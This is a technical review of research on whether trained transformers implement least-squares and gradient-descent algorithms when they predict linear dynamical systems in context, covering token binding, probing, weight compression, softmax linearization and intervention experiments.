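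### Getting more out of six layers

The Richardson iteration uses the same step size in every round. A deep transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it can vary the step size without extra computation and converge much faster.

D'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor (2021), in *Acceleration Methods*, explain why in terms of polynomials. After K rounds, the error along a direction with eigenvalue z is the initial error times (1−α_1z)(1−α_2z)...(1−α_Kz). Each factor removes the error completely at one eigenvalue, z = 1/α_k. With a fixed step size, all K of these zeros sit at the same point in the middle of the range, and the error at both ends shrinks slowly. It is better to spread them out. If the eigenvalues lie between m and M, the best choice comes from the Chebyshev polynomials, which have the smallest possible maximum over an interval. The step sizes, as given in *A Fast Anderson-Chebyshev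 Acceleration for Nonlinear Optimization* (2018), are

α_k = 1 / [ (M+m)/2 + ((M−m)/2) cos((2k−1)π/2K) ].

For a condition number κ = M/m, the best fixed step size guarantees that K rounds reduce the error to at most

((κ−1)/(κ+1))ᴷ

of its initial size. The Chebyshev bound, which *Regularized Nonlinear Acceleration* (2016) derives, is

2bᴷ/(1+b²ᴷ), with b = (√κ−1)/(√κ+1).

With κ = 10 and K = 6, the bounds are 0.30 for the fixed step and 0.04 for Chebyshev. The fixed step would need about 16 rounds to match Chebyshev's bound. For large κ, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to √κ for Chebyshev, compared with κ for the fixed step.

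In practice, applying these step sizes one after another is prone to numerical instability, as the survey *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* (2025) recounts. The usual alternative is a recurrence that also uses the previous iterate:

x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k(s_t − A_t x_k) + β_k(x_k − x_{k−1}).

The last term is momentum, as in the Heavy-Ball method. Von Oswald and colleagues propose this version for transformers. It needs one more block in each token to carry x_{k−1} forward. When they used the method as a benchmark, they tuned its coefficients on the prediction task instead of taking them from the formula.

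The coefficients depend on the range of eigenvalues but not on the individual sequence, so training can store them in the weights. However, the method can fail for eigenvalues outside that range. If the coefficients assume eigenvalues between 1 and 10, six rounds reduce the error at any eigenvalue in that range to 4% or less of its initial size, but they multiply the error at an eigenvalue of 12 by more than four.

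### From possible weights to trained weights

Both propositions prove that weights exist with which causal attention layers can solve least squares at every position. They do not prove that training finds these weights, or that a trained network with equally good predictions uses the same method.

The assumptions are also open to doubt. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) criticizes constructions that start from concatenated tokens, because nothing guarantees that a transformer would form such tokens in its first layer. The propositions also use linear attention, while standard transformers use softmax. Similar constructions are possible in principle with softmax. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) gives weights with which softmax transformers run a Richardson iteration for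 kernel regression, a method that fits nonlinear functions using similarities between inputs. Like the other constructions, this does not by itself show that training produces such weights.

Theory about training covers much simpler cases. According to Cole and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 a sufficient condition for training to produce the construction of Proposition 1, for noiseless systems that preserve the length of vectors. For their own deep construction, Cole and colleagues list as an open question whether trained transformers learn such systems in context at all.

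Experiments have to close this gap, and comparing predictions is not enough, because K steps of gradient descent on Φ and K rounds of the Richardson iteration produce identical outputs. The two methods differ in their intermediate results. If a network updates its prediction step by step, the estimate of s_{t+1} should improve from layer to layer. In Proposition 2, that estimate appears only in the last layer, and earlier layers should contain increasingly accurate approximations of A_t⁻¹s_t.

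## What do the early layers prepare?

Both propositions assume that the tokens are already bound, so a transformer that uses their constructions on an ordinary sequence has to do the binding itself. The theory therefore makes a falsifiable prediction: after training, the vector at position t should contain both s_{t−1} and s_t before any layer starts on the least-squares problem.

A softmax head can do this copying using position alone. If the queries and keys include positional encodings, training can make the query at position t match the key at position t−1 far better than any other key. The head then copies s_{t−1} into an unused part of the residual stream.

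### Copying in the first layer

Von Oswald and colleagues looked for token binding in standard transformers with seven softmax attention layers, MLPs and layer normalization, trained on the basic, fully observed task. The residual stream had 40 numbers per position, enough to hold copies of the ten-dimensional observations.

They first trained linear probes to read earlier observations out of the first layer's output at position 50. The probes recovered s_49 almost perfectly, but their error rose quickly for observations further back. A probe could not have calculated s_49 from s_50, because the matrix connecting the two changes with every sequence and a probe applies the same linear map to all of them. The first layer must have copied the information from earlier positions.

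On average over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's heads put almost all their attention weight on the current and previous positions. Because an attention weight cannot exceed one, an average close to one at some position means that nearly every sequence has a weight close to one there. These heads therefore attend by position, regardless of the observations.

A third test measured how strongly the first layer's output at position t responds to small changes in each observation. Von Oswald and colleagues tracked this sensitivity during training and found it high for the current and previous observations. They also trained linear attention layers to imitate individual softmax layers of a trained network. With larger input dimensions, the imitations became more accurate for every layer except the first, as one would expect if that layer relies on the softmax to single out one position.

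The two-layer hybrid softmax-mesa models show the same copying in their softmax layer. Models with two mesa-layers show weaker, less clear binding and generally perform worse than the hybrids.

Binding in the first layer is less informative than it looks because, according to the paper's appendix, the positional codes enter only that layer's queries and keys. Later layers have no direct access to the codes, so the first layer was the natural place for copying by position. But the design did not force the heads to copy the previous observation rather than, for example, average over the last ten.

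### When one observation is not enough

Partially observed systems allow a sharper test, because the theory also implies how much the network has to copy. Apart from noise, the hidden state follows h_{t+1} = W*h_t, and the transformer receives only s_t = C*h_t. The matrices W* and C* are new for every sequence.

Take a point that moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees, and suppose that one sees only its horizontal coordinate:

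1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, ...

The value 0.5 occurs twice, followed once by −0.5 and once by 1, so no function of the current observation alone can predict the next one. The current and previous observations are enough to predict it, since s_{t+1} = s_t − s_{t−1} at every step. The hidden state has two dimensions, and two one-dimensional observations determine it.

The general argument works the same way. Stack the last k observations into one vector z_t = [s_{t−k+1}; ...; s_t]. Without noise, each of them is a linear function of the hidden state at the start of the window, so

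z_t = O_k h_{t−k+1}, with O_k = [C*; C*W*; ...; C*W*^{k−1}].

If an observation has n_s dimensions and the hidden state n_h, the matrix O_k has k·n_s rows and n_h columns. When k·n_s is at least n_h, and barring degenerate cases, one can recover the hidden state from the stack with the pseudoinverse O_k⁺, which here undoes the multiplication by O_k. Moving the state forward k steps and observing it gives

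s_{t+1} = C*W*^k O_k⁺ z_t.

The next observation is therefore a linear function of the last k observations. Its coefficients depend on the system but not on the time step, so least squares can estimate them from the context, using z_t in place of s_t. If k·n_s is smaller than n_h, different hidden states produce the same stack but generally lead to different next observations.

Von Oswald and colleagues used n_s = 5 and n_h = 15, so k has to be at least 3. A training example for the fitted model then consists of the stack z_{t−1} and its target s_t. It covers four consecutive observations, from s_{t−3} to s_t, and the token at position t has to hold all four. (With full observation, k = 1 and the token has to hold two, as the probes found.)

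In the partially observed models, the probes at position 50 had low errors for s_46, s_47, s_48 and s_49. Including the current observation, that makes five, one more than the minimum. Noise is a plausible reason for the extra one. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise the best prediction is still linear in the stacked observations, but three of them no longer determine the hidden state exactly, and older ones help to average out the noise. They also varied the width of the residual stream between 5 and 80 numbers, and the wider models held clearer copies of past observations.

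The probe results are consistent with the theory that partial observation requires a longer memory, but they don't confirm its exact length. Von Oswald and colleagues set k to 5 in their later probes, in line with their earlier findings rather than the minimum of 3. The data also cover only one pair of dimensions, so they cannot show whether the memory grows with the size of the hidden state, as the formula implies.

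In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) tested this in a different setting. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to forecast a single coordinate of one nonlinear system, and then gave them a coordinate of another system with 3 to 25 variables. To estimate how much of the past the transformers used, they compared the forecasts with those of Markov chains, which predict from a fixed number of recent values. The number of values used by the best-matching chain grew in proportion to the dimension of the new system's long-run motion. The transformers had to infer that dimension from the context, because a single coordinate does not reveal it directly.

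*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for a network to copy the observations before combining them into a forecast. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a single head can only average past values. It smooths too much when the right coefficients have different signs, as they do for the point on the circle, where they are 1 and −1. If the network first stores the observations side by side, later layers can give each one its own coefficient. In partially observed nonlinear systems, Duthé and colleagues found that a single attention layer gathers delayed observations into a substitute for the missing state if the context is long enough and the activations have enough dimensions.

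### Learned features for nonlinear systems

In the nonlinear task, s_{t+1} = W*f(s_t) plus noise, where the small neural network f is the same for all sequences and only W* changes. The transformer can therefore learn f during training and store it in its weights, so it only has to estimate W* from the context. Once the transformer has computed f(s_t) at every position, least squares on the pairs (f(s_{t−1}), s_t) solves the task as before.

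Von Oswald and colleagues found signs of this in the MLP layers, which can compute nonlinear functions of each token. Linear probes could read both f(s_t), which they call the generator's hidden state, and f(s_{t−1}) from the outputs of early MLP layers. They conclude that the network first computes the features and then binds them. But their sensitivity plots for the same task show that the first layer's output already depends on the current and several previous observations. The network may therefore copy raw observations first and then compute the features of the current and previous ones.

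Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied regression prompts and dynamical systems in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, which gives a clearer picture of the order. They trained 12-layer transformers on prompts in which each label is a linear function of f(x), where f is a fixed random network with one to four layers. The linear function changes with every prompt. Inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens, so the transformer has to compute f(x) at the input's token, copy it to the label's token and then fit the linear function.

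Their probes showed the three stages in that order, though the copies were imperfect. In the cleanest case, where f had four layers, the transformer had computed the features by layer 5 and copied them at layer 6. From layer 7 on, the activations moved steadily closer to the ridge regression prediction.

Guo and colleagues also trained transformers on a dynamical system whose next state depends on f applied to the last three observations. For this task, the network has to copy information twice. It first gathers the raw observations to compute f, and later attaches the previous position's features to the current observation, which is their target. In the one transformer they probed, a copy of the preceding observation appeared at layer 3 and a copy of the one before that at layer 4. The features became readable between layers 4 and 6, and the previous position's features then also appeared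 in the current token, but features from two or more positions back did not. Regression on input-target pairs would need this selective copying, which a general tendency to spread information would not produce.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether preparation and solving are separable. They cut a trained transformer at layer 4, where the probes suggested that preparation ended, and fed plain linear regression problems into the upper part through a newly trained one-layer transformer. The combined model solved the problems almost optimally. A one-layer transformer trained alone on these prompts did no better than a trivial predictor, so the added layer could not have solved them by itself. The upper layers can evidently solve regression problems from a different source, as long as the problems are in a suitable format.

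Attention layers can also compute features, without MLPs. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, give explicit weights with which attention layers compute powers of the input or splines (piecewise polynomials). A final linear attention layer then approximates the least-squares fit on these features. Each token holds an input and its label from the start, so the construction needs no binding. They also trained transformers on random polynomials of degree four and found that versions without MLPs had only slightly larger errors. However, they compared only the models' losses and did not examine their internals, so the paper shows that attention can build such features, but not that trained models build them in this way.

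### The same copying in language models

Language-model researchers knew about token binding before anyone applied it to least squares. It is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that continues repeated patterns. If token B follows token A in a text and A appears again later, the circuit predicts B. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first layer uses positional information to copy A into the token for B. The second layer can then use the second A to locate that token and retrieve B. One layer would not be enough, because B and the second A initially have no information in common.

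The least-squares constructions need the same format, with the previous token as the key and the current token as the value. They differ from the induction-head account only in what the next layer does with these tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of induction heads to a sudden change early in the training of language models, when in-context learning improves. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that copying matters at this point because it assembles the training set for an inner regression problem. The timing is equally consistent with this explanation and the original induction-head account.

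To test whether copying also appears with real text, von Oswald and colleagues trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The models had either two attention layers without MLPs or four with them, and a context of 1,024 tokens. The first layer always used softmax attention, and the later layers used softmax attention, linear attention or mesa-layers. Copying heads appeared in the first layer of every type of model. In a two-layer softmax model, attention maps averaged over 256 sequences show several heads that attend a fixed distance back, with the distance and width varying between heads. These patterns are more varied than those in the synthetic models, which is unsurprising because the next word depends on much more than the current one.

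They also hard-coded the copying by replacing the first softmax layer with a fixed operation that shifts every key by one position, so that each token's value is paired with the previous token's key. The one remaining attention layer still learned well in context. This pairing therefore seems to be the first layer's main contribution to this kind of in-context learning.

### How much does copying say about the algorithm?

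Token binding is among the best-supported parts of the reconstruction. Probes, attention maps and sensitivities all support it, and it occurs in several architectures and in models trained on text. Little of this evidence shows that later layers use the bound pairs for regression, but binding causes errors on regression prompts, which suggests that later layers do use them.

The larger difficulty is that almost any method of learning from a sequence needs information about which token followed which. Finding token binding therefore does little to favour the least-squares account over the alternatives, although its absence would have been strong evidence against that account. The learned features are somewhat more specific to least squares, because a network that computes f(s_t) has put the data into a form that a linear model can fit.

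The transformers that Bao and colleagues studied combine successive observations much as the least-squares account requires, but then appear to rely on counting. Their forecasts match a table of how often each short sequence of values leads to each next value, and their errors shrink with context length at the rate expected of such counts. Counting works there because the researchers sorted the observations into a limited number of bins, so the same values recur. The models of von Oswald and colleagues cannot rely on simple counting, because they receive ten-dimensional continuous observations, which practically never repeat exactly. They could still use a full induction head, which could look for the most similar past observation and predict whatever came after it.

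## What do the later layers compute?

Token binding gives the later layers pairs of inputs and targets. To find out what those layers do with the pairs, von Oswald and colleagues first studied networks whose input tokens already held neighbouring observations, so the networks did not have to bind tokens themselves. These networks consisted only of linear attention, without softmax, MLPs or layer normalization, and were trained on the basic task, with fully observed ten-dimensional states.

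### One layer of linear attention

A single trained layer with two heads performs one step of gradient descent. During training, its test loss fell to that of Proposition 1 with the best step size, and after training the two losses agreed at every position in the sequence. The two matrix products that determine a head's behaviour, W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V, also show the block pattern of Proposition 1, with some faint extra structure that von Oswald and colleagues trace to a slightly modified objective. When they fitted the initial model Φ₀ as well as the step size, one gradient step reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

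This is the best-supported and least surprising result about the later layers. A linear attention layer can only add up stored vectors, each weighted by a dot product, so the model could learn few other ways to use the pairs.

### Six layers and CompressedAlg

A six-layer network is much harder to interpret. Each linear attention layer multiplies a value, a key and a query, so its output is cubic in its input, and six layers in a row can compute a polynomial of degree 3⁶ = 729.

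The trained weights were nevertheless simple. Each token had the four ten-number blocks of Proposition 2, and each layer had four heads. Von Oswald and colleagues computed the two 40 × 40 matrix products for every head and found that they consisted largely of 10 × 10 blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. They rebuilt each product from exact multiples of the identity, using the average of each trained block's diagonal as the scale, and set everything else to zero. This leaves 16 numbers per head instead of 3,200, or 384 instead of 76,800 for the whole network. They call the result CompressedAlg-6.

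On test sequences, the trained network's loss converged to that of CompressedAlg-6. In a second test, the network was retrained from the same initial weights, and its weight products were averaged with the compressed ones. Over five random seeds, the averaged network performed almost as well as the trained one, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated algorithms would normally produce a network that performs badly.

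Most of the five-layer regression models of 2022 failed a similar averaging test against GD++. The test was easier for CompressedAlg, because its scales are taken directly from the trained network, without assuming a particular algorithm. The test is also lenient, since averaging keeps half of what the compression removes. The direct comparison of losses is therefore stronger evidence that the 384 numbers are enough.

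Blocks proportional to the identity do not identify the algorithm, however. They treat all directions alike, as one would expect of almost any good solution, because rotating every observation in a sequence produces an equally likely sequence. Depending on its 384 numbers, a network of this form could implement Proposition 1, Proposition 2, a causal version of GD++ or a mixture of them. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the expression as convoluted and could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2.

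Lutz and colleagues needed only three numbers to describe a layer of their matrix-completion networks, while CompressedAlg needs 64. Their algorithm may have been easier to extract because their networks had only one problem to solve per prompt, whereas a sequence model has to solve a different one at every position.

### Probing for the prediction and for the preconditioned query

Because the weights were inconclusive, von Oswald and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations, with a separate probe of each kind for every layer and context length. Target probes predict the next observation, s_{t+1}. Preconditioning probes predict A_t⁻¹s_t, the vector that the early layers should compute under Proposition 2.

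Both kinds became more accurate with depth and with context length. This does not quite fit Proposition 2, in which the prediction appears only in the last layer. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training produced a hybrid algorithm, which lowers the fitted model's error from layer to layer while improving the conditioning of the problem.

A small change to Proposition 2 shows that one layer can do both jobs. Let each token hold a running prediction p, which starts at 0, and a vector r, which starts at s_t. Every layer uses r as its query and makes the updates

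p ← p + αBr and r ← r − αA_t r,

where B = Σ s_{i+1}s_iᵀ, as before. Both updates need the same dot products s_iᵀr, so a single linear attention head can compute the two sums over the context. After K layers, p equals Φ_K s_t, the prediction after K full-batch gradient steps. For the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 with α = 0.32 and no penalty, p takes the values 0.05, 0.08 and 0.098 on its way to the correct 0.125. If the token also adds up the successive values of r, that sum times α approaches A_t⁻¹s_t. As in Proposition 2, the stored observations never change, which avoids the causal bias.

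In such a network, both probes would improve together. Nobody has shown that the trained networks use exactly these updates, but the probe results are consistent with ordinary gradient descent at every position.

### How much do the probes prove?

The target probes are weak evidence on their own. Training forces the last layer to predict s_{t+1}, and in many deep networks each layer computes features that make the final answer easier to read off. Decoding should therefore improve with depth whether or not the network is optimizing anything.

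*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* reports that the predictions of LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, did not improve across layers on regression prompts. This suggests that stacking layers does not by itself produce gradual improvement, but it does not show which algorithm produces the improvement in transformers.

The preconditioning probes are more specific, because the training loss does not require the network to compute A_t⁻¹s_t. In a control experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained six-layer linear networks on sequences that all shared one matrix W*, so the networks had nothing to infer from the context. Preconditioning probes performed worse on these networks and barely improved from layer to layer, so depth alone does not produce the effect. But the control removes in-context learning, so it cannot distinguish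 the proposed algorithm from other ways of learning in context.

Three details of the method limit what the probe results show. A_t⁻¹s_t always points partly in the same direction as s_t, so a probe can recover some of it before any layer has computed anything, and only the improvement over the layers counts as evidence. The probes' target was also only an approximation of A_t⁻¹s_t, which Von Oswald and colleagues computed with six steps of the Chebyshev method, the accelerated form of the algorithm under test. Finally, because each layer had its own probe, the results do not show that the network keeps its estimate in one place and updates it there. Applying the same probe to every layer would test this.

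In his December 2023 talk, von Oswald said that for deeper models "we fall back to linear probes", and called the plot on the slide "a cherry picked result". Cherry-picking is less of a concern for the numerical results in the revised paper, because they are averages over five random seeds.

### Loss curves of standard transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues repeated the analysis on standard transformers, which received one observation per token. Both kinds of probe again improved in deeper layers and with more context.

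Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the networks' losses with those of Proposition 2. On the basic task, the error of a three-layer transformer fell with context length almost exactly as the error of three steps of Proposition 2 did. A seven-layer transformer matched seven steps equally well, and linear networks had shown similar agreement. The researchers used the Chebyshev version of Proposition 2 and chose its coefficients to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is not a result of curve fitting.

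The agreement is still only between average errors. The published comparison for these deeper sequence models does not include the stricter test from the 2022 regression study, which compared the methods' sensitivities to the query. Training and tuning also minimized the same prediction error, and two good methods with similar amounts of computation may reach similar errors for that reason alone. The three-layer result is stronger evidence because the error after only three steps is still clearly above that of exact least squares, so the agreement does not simply reflect both methods having reached the optimum.

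The number of layers matches the algorithm less closely than the curves do. Seven steps of Proposition 2 consist of six rounds of preconditioning and a final gradient step, all on pairs that are already bound. A seven-layer transformer uses its first layer to bind the pairs, which leaves six attention layers for seven steps. If the transformer does run this kind of algorithm, at least one of its layers must perform more than one step. That is plausible, since each layer has four heads and an MLP, but it means the layers don't correspond one-to-one with the steps.

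*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates* shows why one should compare methods layer by layer. The study trained softmax transformers on regression prompts and then trained a new readout for every layer, which turned each layer's activations into predictions. It compared these with the iterates of gradient descent and of Newton's method for inverting a matrix. For an input matrix S, the Newton iteration is

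M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k,

where M_k approximates the inverse of S. Each iteration squares the remaining error factor I − M_k S. In terms of the Neumann series behind Proposition 2, this doubles the number of terms, whereas a layer of Proposition 2 adds just one.

In the comparison, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, which multiply the number of terms by eight. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. All these methods converge to the same least-squares solution, so the final losses of deep networks could not have distinguished them. Von Oswald and colleagues did not test their sequence models against Newton's method in this way. Their probes show that the estimates improve with depth, but not whether they improve at the rate Proposition 2 implies.

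### The two harder tasks

The same tests gave similar results on the partially observed and nonlinear tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues applied Proposition 2 to the stacks z_t of past observations for partial observation, and to the features f(s_t) for the nonlinear task. The preconditioning probes used the corresponding targets, such as

(Z_{t−1}Z_{t−1}ᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹z_t,

where the columns of Z_{t−1} are the earlier stacks. In both tasks, both kinds of probe improved over the layers.

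Seven steps of Proposition 2 on the right features also had nearly the same error curve as a seven-layer transformer, with a somewhat closer match on the nonlinear task. This extends the account beyond the simplest case, but the comparison could now mislead in another way, because Proposition 2 was given perfect features while the transformer had to construct its own. If the transformer's features were slightly worse and its solver slightly better, the two differences could cancel and the curves would still agree.

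### Do softmax layers behave like linear ones?

Both propositions require linear attention, so they can describe a standard transformer only if its softmax layers behave almost linearly. Softmax does this when all the scores are small. If x_i is the score at position i and x̄ is the average score, then

exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j) ≈ (1/t)(1 + x_i − x̄).

The attention weights are then nearly equal and differ from one another in proportion to the scores. The output is an average of all the values plus a term that is linear in the query.

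That average is of no use for a gradient step, but a second head can cancel it. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, showed that training finds this trick. They trained one layer of softmax attention with several heads on regression prompts, starting from random weights. The heads split into two groups with similar score scales ω but opposite signs, and their output scales μ also had opposite signs. For two such heads and L examples, the averages cancel and the sum is approximately

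(2μω/L) Σ (y_i − ȳ) x_iᵀx,

where x is the query and ȳ is the average label. This is one step of gradient descent after subtracting the average from the labels.

Cancellation is impossible with a single head. He et al. found that a single-head layer instead learns kernel regression, which averages the labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Its error was higher than the multi-head layer's. Dividing by L, which softmax does automatically, also helped the multi-head layer handle prompts longer than those in training.

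He and colleagues studied one layer that makes one prediction per prompt. To see whether softmax layers act linearly in deep sequence models, von Oswald and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They trained standard transformers on observations with 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60 dimensions, using context lengths four times the dimension. From each trained transformer they took one softmax attention layer, recorded its inputs and outputs, and trained a linear attention layer to produce the same outputs from those inputs. They then replaced the original layer with the linear one and measured the loss of the whole network.

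Replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss at high dimensions, but replacing the first layer raised it substantially at every dimension. This is expected if the first layer binds tokens, because a copying head relies on the softmax to single out one position. A linear head would have to give every other earlier position a score of zero. Doing this exactly throughout a sequence would require keys with about as many dimensions as the sequence has positions.

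The experiment goes further than the probes because it changes the network and measures the effect on its predictions. It still leaves some doubt, because von Oswald and colleagues replaced only one layer at a time, leaving the other softmax layers and the MLPs in place. The approximation was also worse at low dimensions, and their probing and loss comparisons for the basic task used ten dimensions, towards the lower end of the range. A layer that acts linearly also isn't necessarily solving least squares, since linear attention can compute many other things.

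### Least squares or retrieval?

The linearization result does count against the main rival explanation, in which a full induction head uses the bound pairs as a lookup table. With continuous vectors, this amounts to softmax kernel regression:

ŝ_{t+1} = Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} a_i s_{i+1}, with a_i = exp(β s_iᵀs_t) / Σ_j exp(β s_jᵀs_t).

The larger β is, the more the prediction depends on the single best match. Retrieval therefore needs a sharply nonlinear softmax, and a linear layer should be a poor substitute for it.

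Retrieval is also a bad strategy for this task when the dimension is high. Suppose there is no noise and the best match for s_t is s_i. Since W* preserves distances,

‖s_{i+1} − s_{t+1}‖ = ‖W*(s_i − s_t)‖ = ‖s_i − s_t‖.

The error in the prediction equals the error in the match. To guarantee a match within a given relative distance, the number of past observations must grow exponentially with the dimension, but here the context grows only in proportion to the dimension.

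Least squares can predict s_{t+1} even when no past observation is close to s_t. If s_t is a weighted sum of past observations, Σ c_i s_i, then without noise s_{t+1} is the same weighted sum of their successors, Σ c_i s_{i+1}. In n dimensions, n linearly independent observations are enough to write any s_t this way. Some of the c_i will usually be negative, which softmax weights cannot be.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared kernel regression with least squares, again using four observations per dimension. They tuned β for kernel regression at each dimension and the regularization strength for least squares. Least squares always had the lower error, and its error depended only weakly on the dimension, while the error of kernel regression rose as the dimension grew. They repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise.

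This comparison involves no trained network. It shows which method would work well if a network learned it. The evidence that transformers learned something closer to least squares comes from their low losses and the linearization test. The argument is also weaker at low dimensions, where close matches are easier to find and the softmax layers behaved less linearly.

The models of Bao and colleagues, which appear to rely on counting, show that a transformer's method depends heavily on the task. Bao and colleagues used the forecasts to reconstruct a table of transition probabilities between short sequences of values. The table's leading eigenvalues, which describe the slowest patterns in the dynamics, closely matched those of the true system. A transformer can thus capture a system's dynamics without fitting a linear map. The least-squares account should therefore be read as describing networks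 trained on continuous, fairly high-dimensional and nearly linear data.

### Does the network use what the probes find?

None of this evidence shows that the later layers use A_t⁻¹s_t to make their predictions. A model may not use a quantity that can be decoded from its activations. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) gives examples from nine models trained to forecast time series. The parameters of the underlying laws were usually easy to decode from the activations, even when changing those parameters in the input had little effect on the forecast or shifted it in the wrong direction.

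The usual remedy is to intervene on the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the basic method, activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. This method can also mislead, because the edited state may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and a second circuit may do the same job as the edited one.

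If the least-squares account is right and x is the network's estimate of A_t⁻¹s_t, the final prediction is Bx. Replacing x with another vector x′ just before the final step should then change the prediction to Bx′, and doubling x should double the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues report no intervention of this kind, so the evidence for the role of the preconditioned query comes from probes and the agreement of losses.

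The closest later experiment edits the fitted model instead. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and one head per layer, on regression prompts of the form y = wx, where w is a single number. They fitted a map from w and w² to the activations, used it to write w = 0.5 into the network, and checked whether the outputs matched that value. The edit worked fully in 4 models, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16. In two of the partial cases, the network had encoded the square of w, so it behaved as if w were either 0.5 or −0.5. Many of the smaller models did not encode w in a readable form, which may explain some of the failures.

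Their second task resembles the linear dynamical systems more closely. The state of an undamped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, consists of its position and velocity, and a 2 × 2 matrix turns the present state into the next one. The matrix differs between sequences, so the transformer has to infer it from the context. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods for predicting the next state. One applies the exact one-step matrix, and the others are approximations that work well only for short time steps. Linear probes could recover the characteristic quantities of all three methods.

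To distinguish between the three methods, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with a reconstruction based on one method's quantity alone. With the one-step matrix, 18 of the 25 edited models still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, and the errors were about ten times smaller. To check whether the other two quantities could be by-products, they generated artificial activations from the one-step matrix alone. Probes recovered the other methods' quantities from these about as well as from the real networks. Probes could likewise recover A_t⁻¹s_t from a network that used some related quantity instead. The evidence was much weaker for damped oscillators, and Kantamneni and colleagues caution against generalizing.

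These experiments support the idea that a transformer can infer a linear map from its context and use it to predict. They do not show how it computes the map, because every method of solving least squares gives the same one. The test also does not transfer directly to the larger networks. The four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix fit easily into the activations at one position. A ten-dimensional system has a matrix with 100 entries, but the standard transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on the basic task have only 40 numbers per position in the residual stream. Such a network largely has to work with products such as Φ_t s_t and A_t⁻¹s_t, which have ten entries each, so an intervention would have to target those.

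## When does the algorithm appear, and what does it do on unfamiliar prompts?

Researchers can change a network's training data as well as edit its activations. If a network fits W* in context only because W* differs between sequences, the signs of least squares should remain when the changed data still vary W* and disappear when W* is constant. Von Oswald and colleagues tried one change of each kind, using fully observed systems and linear networks whose tokens were already bound.

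### Two changes to the training data

For the first change, the researchers replaced the orthogonal matrices of the main experiments with random ones whose eigenvalues lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so that the observations eventually shrink. (Such a matrix can still stretch a vector for a few steps before shrinking it. This probably explains why about 2% of the sequences reached very large values, which the researchers clipped to between −2 and 2.)

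The signs of least squares persisted. A single layer had the same error as one gradient step at every context length, and its weights had the same clean block structure as before. In six-layer networks, the probes for A_t⁻¹s_t improved with depth and context length, and the error resembled that of Proposition 2. These results, which von Oswald and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that the algorithm does not depend on the geometry of orthogonal matrices. Deeper networks performed better than a single layer, in line with the limit Cole and colleagues proved for single layers on contracting systems.

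For the second change, all sequences shared one orthogonal W* and differed only in their starting point and noise. This is the control experiment in which the preconditioning probes barely improved from layer to layer. The other signs of the algorithm also disappeared. A single linear layer had a far lower error than one gradient step, and its weights were less structured and harder to interpret. The trained networks also beat the optimization algorithms from early in the sequence, when the context contains too few observations to determine W*, so they must have learned W* during training.

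It is easy to see how even one linear layer can do this. Its value matrix can store W*, so that position i contributes W*s_i, and the layer can compute

η Σ_{i≤t} W*s_i (s_iᵀs_t).

The term for i = t is a multiple of W*s_t, which points in exactly the right direction. A gradient step has no such term, because it can only use targets that have already appeared. Whether the trained layer used this solution is unknown.

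The shared-matrix experiment shows that whether linear attention trained on sequences learns to solve least squares depends on the training data. But it compares only two extremes, a new matrix for every sequence and a single matrix shared by all of them.

### Between one system and infinitely many

A network trained on, say, fifty matrices could store all fifty and use the context only to identify which one applies. Its predictions would still improve with context, and it would need less context than least squares. Without noise, one pair of observations would normally be enough to identify the matrix, whereas least squares needs ten pairs in ten dimensions. Falling error within a sequence is therefore not enough to show that a network fits a model.

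Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the transition between recognizing and estimating. Their data came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. They drew K chains over ten states and trained two-layer transformers with softmax attention and MLPs on sequences from this fixed set. They then tested the networks on the same chains and on new ones.

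Early in training, for almost every number of training chains, the networks based their predictions on how often each state had occurred in the context. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized them and failed on new ones. Above that number, the networks abruptly formed an induction head, which averages over all earlier matches and so also works on new chains. With up to roughly 7,000 chains, further training replaced the induction head with memorization. Gibson and colleagues estimate that beyond 7,000 the networks would never memorize the chains, but they extrapolated this figure.

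They also traced how the memorizing networks work. The first layer copies the previous state, as it does in the generalizing networks, so this token binding precedes both memorization and generalization. The first MLP then encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a single vector that identifies the chain. The second MLP uses this vector and the current state to look up the stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

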